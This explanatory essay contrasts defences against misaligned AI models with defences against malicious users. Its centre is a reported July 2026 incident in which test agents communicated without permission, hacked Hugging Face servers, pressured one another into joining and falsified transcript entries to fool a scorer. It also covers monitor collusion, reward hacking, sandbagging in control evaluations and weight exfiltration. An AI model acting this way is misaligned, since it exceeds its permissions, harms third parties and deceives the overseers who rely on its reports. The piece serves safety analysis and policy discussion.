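### How a misaligned model differs from a malicious user

A model usually helps its developer stop malicious users by refusing harmful requests, so those users have to find a jailbreak. If the model itself is misaligned, its refusals don't help, because there may be no harmful request to refuse.

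The developer also can't fully trust AI monitors. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches may share that model's goals and decide not to report it. Shah and colleagues therefore think any argument that supervision makes a model safe should hold even if the monitors collude with the model. A developer could use an older model that it trusts more as the monitor, but the older model may not understand all of the newer model's actions.

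When the model itself is the threat, the developer uses access control to limit which files, tools and networks the model can use, rather than to check who a customer is. Monitoring focuses on the model's actions and written reasoning instead of payment cards and links between accounts. Access to written reasoning is an advantage over the misuse case, where the developer can't read the user's thoughts, but it may not show everything that influences the model. If the developer also uses the monitor's verdicts in training, the model may learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up, so Shah and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring separate from training.

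Protection also has to begin earlier. Customers can't misuse a model until they have access to it, but a misaligned model can do damage as soon as it has tools, even during training. A framework that requires safeguards only as a condition of release doesn't cover this period.

Testing is harder too. A skilled tester can do most of what a malicious user would do, but no person can imitate a model that runs as thousands of copies at once. In a control evaluation, testers fine-tune or prompt the model to attempt a harmless substitute for a harmful task, then measure how often the defenses stop it. Testers assume the model will try to cause harm, so they don't first have to determine whether it is misaligned. However, if the model performs below its ability, the defenses will look better than they are.

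Finally, copies of a model tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 unconnected people each have a 1% chance of attempting something dangerous on a given day. The developer can expect about 10 attempts a day and will almost never see more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model all make the attempt on the same day, one day in a hundred. The average is still 10 a day, but on that day a security team that can handle 25 attempts will face 1,000.

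Identical copies also help the developer, because withdrawing a faulty model stops every copy on its servers, whereas banning one malicious user does not stop the next.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work.

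According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unapproved way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report adds that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

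About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Most already had the expected answer, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

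Accounts differ on whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote that they were completing a task and may not have considered it cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later read the agents' reasoning and found that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. Both accounts could be partly right, since an agent can know that it lacks permission without wanting to do damage. Acting with that knowledge is enough for misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition.

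METR looked at 533 copies of the model that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one copy that stopped because the attack went beyond its instructions, then continued when another copy gave it the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Other copies refused to take part.

Some of the behavior came from training. One agent had to rebuild software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that such behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

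### The missed warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, staff saw an agent exchanging messages without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to the ExploitGym tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI shut down the affected system and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were communicating again the next day.

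The people leading the response didn't yet realize that agents were cooperating. They repaired the system as they would after an ordinary security fault, which left the agents' behavior unchanged. OpenAI connected its own investigation to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, and the agreed scope didn't cover how effective its safeguards were. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, so the collusion problem applied to the investigation too, and METR says it can't rule out that the model lied or misled them.

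Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the entries were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim in these cases was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

### Which measures carry over

The agents were already inside OpenAI's systems, so checking customers' identities or banning their accounts would have made no difference. The table shows how the six categories of measures apply to a misaligned model.

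| Category | What still helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | A model can't use a skill it lacks, whoever directs it | Filtering out weapons knowledge does little against hacking |
| Behavioral alignment | Training can cover the model's own decisions | Refusing users' requests, if no user made one |
| Detection and intervention | Monitors that can alert staff or stop a task | Account bans |
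| Access control | Sandboxes and narrow permissions | Identity checks and customer tiers |
| Weight security | Limits on output and narrow interfaces | Background checks |
| Supporting ecosystem measures | Patching and intrusion detection at other organizations | Little changes |

The measure in the last row made a difference in July. Hugging Face's defenses didn't depend on knowing whether the intruder was a person. The company cut the attackers off on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI had noticed the attack.

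Containment was the most relevant measure, and it failed. In response, OpenAI is adding more layers and now requires risky code to run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, so that breaking through one barrier isn't enough to reach the internet. But a capable model can keep testing all of the layers.

The safeguards OpenAI uses for customers might also have helped. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

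These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, which had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough, because it would still leave 7 of the 700 attackers, and one successful agent can share its discovery with the rest.

The incident also revealed a conflict between the measures against the two kinds of threat. To estimate how much a model could help a criminal, a developer has to test it without the safeguards that would block that help. But a misaligned model is most dangerous when those safeguards are off. The developer can reduce this conflict by disabling the filters that would distort the measurement and keeping the sandbox and the monitors. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools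 in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### Keeping a model from copying itself out

Some people worry that a misaligned model could copy its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. Limits on how much data can leave the servers would slow the model as much as they would slow a thief, because the weights are the same size in both cases.

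Narrow interfaces also work for both, because an AI agent that helps with research can use the same approved functions as a human engineer.

Other parts of weight security also need changes. A rule that two people must approve a sensitive change provides much less protection if both ask the same model whether the change is safe. Recalculating answers on a trusted server can detect a hacked server, but not data that the model itself has encoded in its answers, because the trusted server runs the same model and would get the same result. To leak its weights this way, the model would first need some way to read them, so narrow interfaces remain the more basic protection.

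If a model behaves badly while it is still on the developer's servers, the developer can remove it from use, but it cannot do this with a copy that has escaped. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model and with models derived from it. The company moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

### When a person and a model act together

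Some cases involve both a bad actor and a dangerous model. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, without the public version's safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could use an unrestricted model to organize a major cyberattack, or get a well-behaved one to hand its weights to a foreign government. An outsider who broke in could do the same, and neither would have to steal the model to avoid the public safeguards.

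Transformer described the July models as free of guardrails. According to METR, the cyber classifiers were off, but neither model was helpful-only, meaning trained to accept every request. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what a helpful-only model would do for a malicious employee.

When an agent copies secret files, investigators may not know whether the idea came from the model or from an employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which is about models in government agencies, argues that the two risks can be "functionally indistinguishable", and that programs for detecting insider threats haven't adapted to AI. Logs therefore need to record who gave the agent its instructions as well as what it did. A developer could also treat access to unrestricted models like access to the weights and limit it to a few named people with a stated purpose.

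A misaligned model could also recruit a malicious person to help steal its weights, as Shah and colleagues point out. The person could enter a building or carry out a disk, and the model may know the company's code better than most employees do. Shah and colleagues expect developers to do best by combining measures against misuse and misalignment, but note that threats involving both may also need measures of their own. For instance, companies could train staff to report any model that asks them to keep a secret or help it get around a rule.

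OpenAI expects human attackers to copy the tactics of the July agents. A criminal directing hundreds of cooperating agents would be ordinary misuse, but defenders would face much the same speed and persistence as Hugging Face did.

### What outsiders can learn about internal use

The public can't see how developers use unreleased models, and the law does little to change this. According to Transformer, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for how developers manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Under SB 53, developers send risk assessments to a state office, normally every three months, and the office doesn't have to publish them. Transformer reports that a single adviser at the office reviews them. A newer Illinois law, SB 315, will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its safety plan, but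 not whether the plan is adequate.

Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, pointed out that the Hugging Face incident apparently wouldn't have been reportable under any of the three laws. OpenAI disclosed it the day after making the connection. But the company apparently took at least ten weeks to disclose another incident, in which an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep test results private and posted them online.

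*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would have to argue that this use is safe. The developer would share details about insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence, which makes sense because such details could help an attacker.

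Independent researchers can also examine models before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. All four took part voluntarily, so such scrutiny depends on their continued cooperation.

### Can better alignment make misuse worse?

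A model that reliably does what people want is safer if those people have good intentions, and more dangerous if they don't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every intellectual ability. Their argument has three steps:

1. A misaligned AGI has goals that its designers didn't intend. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so it has a reason to take control from humans.
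2. An aligned AGI does what its designers or users want. Whoever controls it could gain more power over other people than any existing technology provides.
3. People can carry out a deliberate plan with an AGI only if it follows their instructions well enough. Alignment therefore reduces the danger in the first step but may increase the danger in the second.

They consider two main objections to the first step. One is that extreme power may not help much more than moderate power, and seeking it could take a lot of effort. They reply that it would take a vastly superior system little effort, and that more power always helps with an open-ended goal, such as producing as much of something as possible. The other objection is that an AGI might act on many competing habits instead of pursuing one goal. They reply that it would probably still be able to plan, and that training could select for power-seeking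 habits because they are useful.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument credible but not established. The July incident is a small parallel because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. But they did this to pass a test, which is far from a plan to take control of humanity.

The third step depends on whom the model obeys. An aligned model will refuse terrorists if its developer wants it to, and refusal training is a form of alignment. This answers the objection only while the developer means well and keeps control of the model. A thief who has the weights can retrain the model to obey him, and he benefits from everything else that made it reliable.

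Reliability also helps users who deceive the model. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude reported passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down. Alignment training normally aims to make models honest, but a more accurate model would have been more useful to the attackers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that developers could in principle align a model without increasing the risk of misuse, although many current alignment techniques plausibly do increase it. They consider robustness, AI control and especially good governance essential to reducing the risk that people misuse aligned AGI.

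Robustness and sandboxing would help against both malicious users and a model that is itself the threat. A robust model keeps to its rules when a user tries to jailbreak it or another agent pressures it with a deadline. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which could help in both situations. A sandbox without internet access restricts an agent in the same way whether it acts on its own or follows a criminal's orders.

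The developer operates the sandbox and the monitors and can switch them off, so these control measures offer no protection if the company's own leaders want to misuse the model or a government forces them to. Governance has to cover this weakness. Someone outside the company would need the information to notice the misuse and the authority to stop it.
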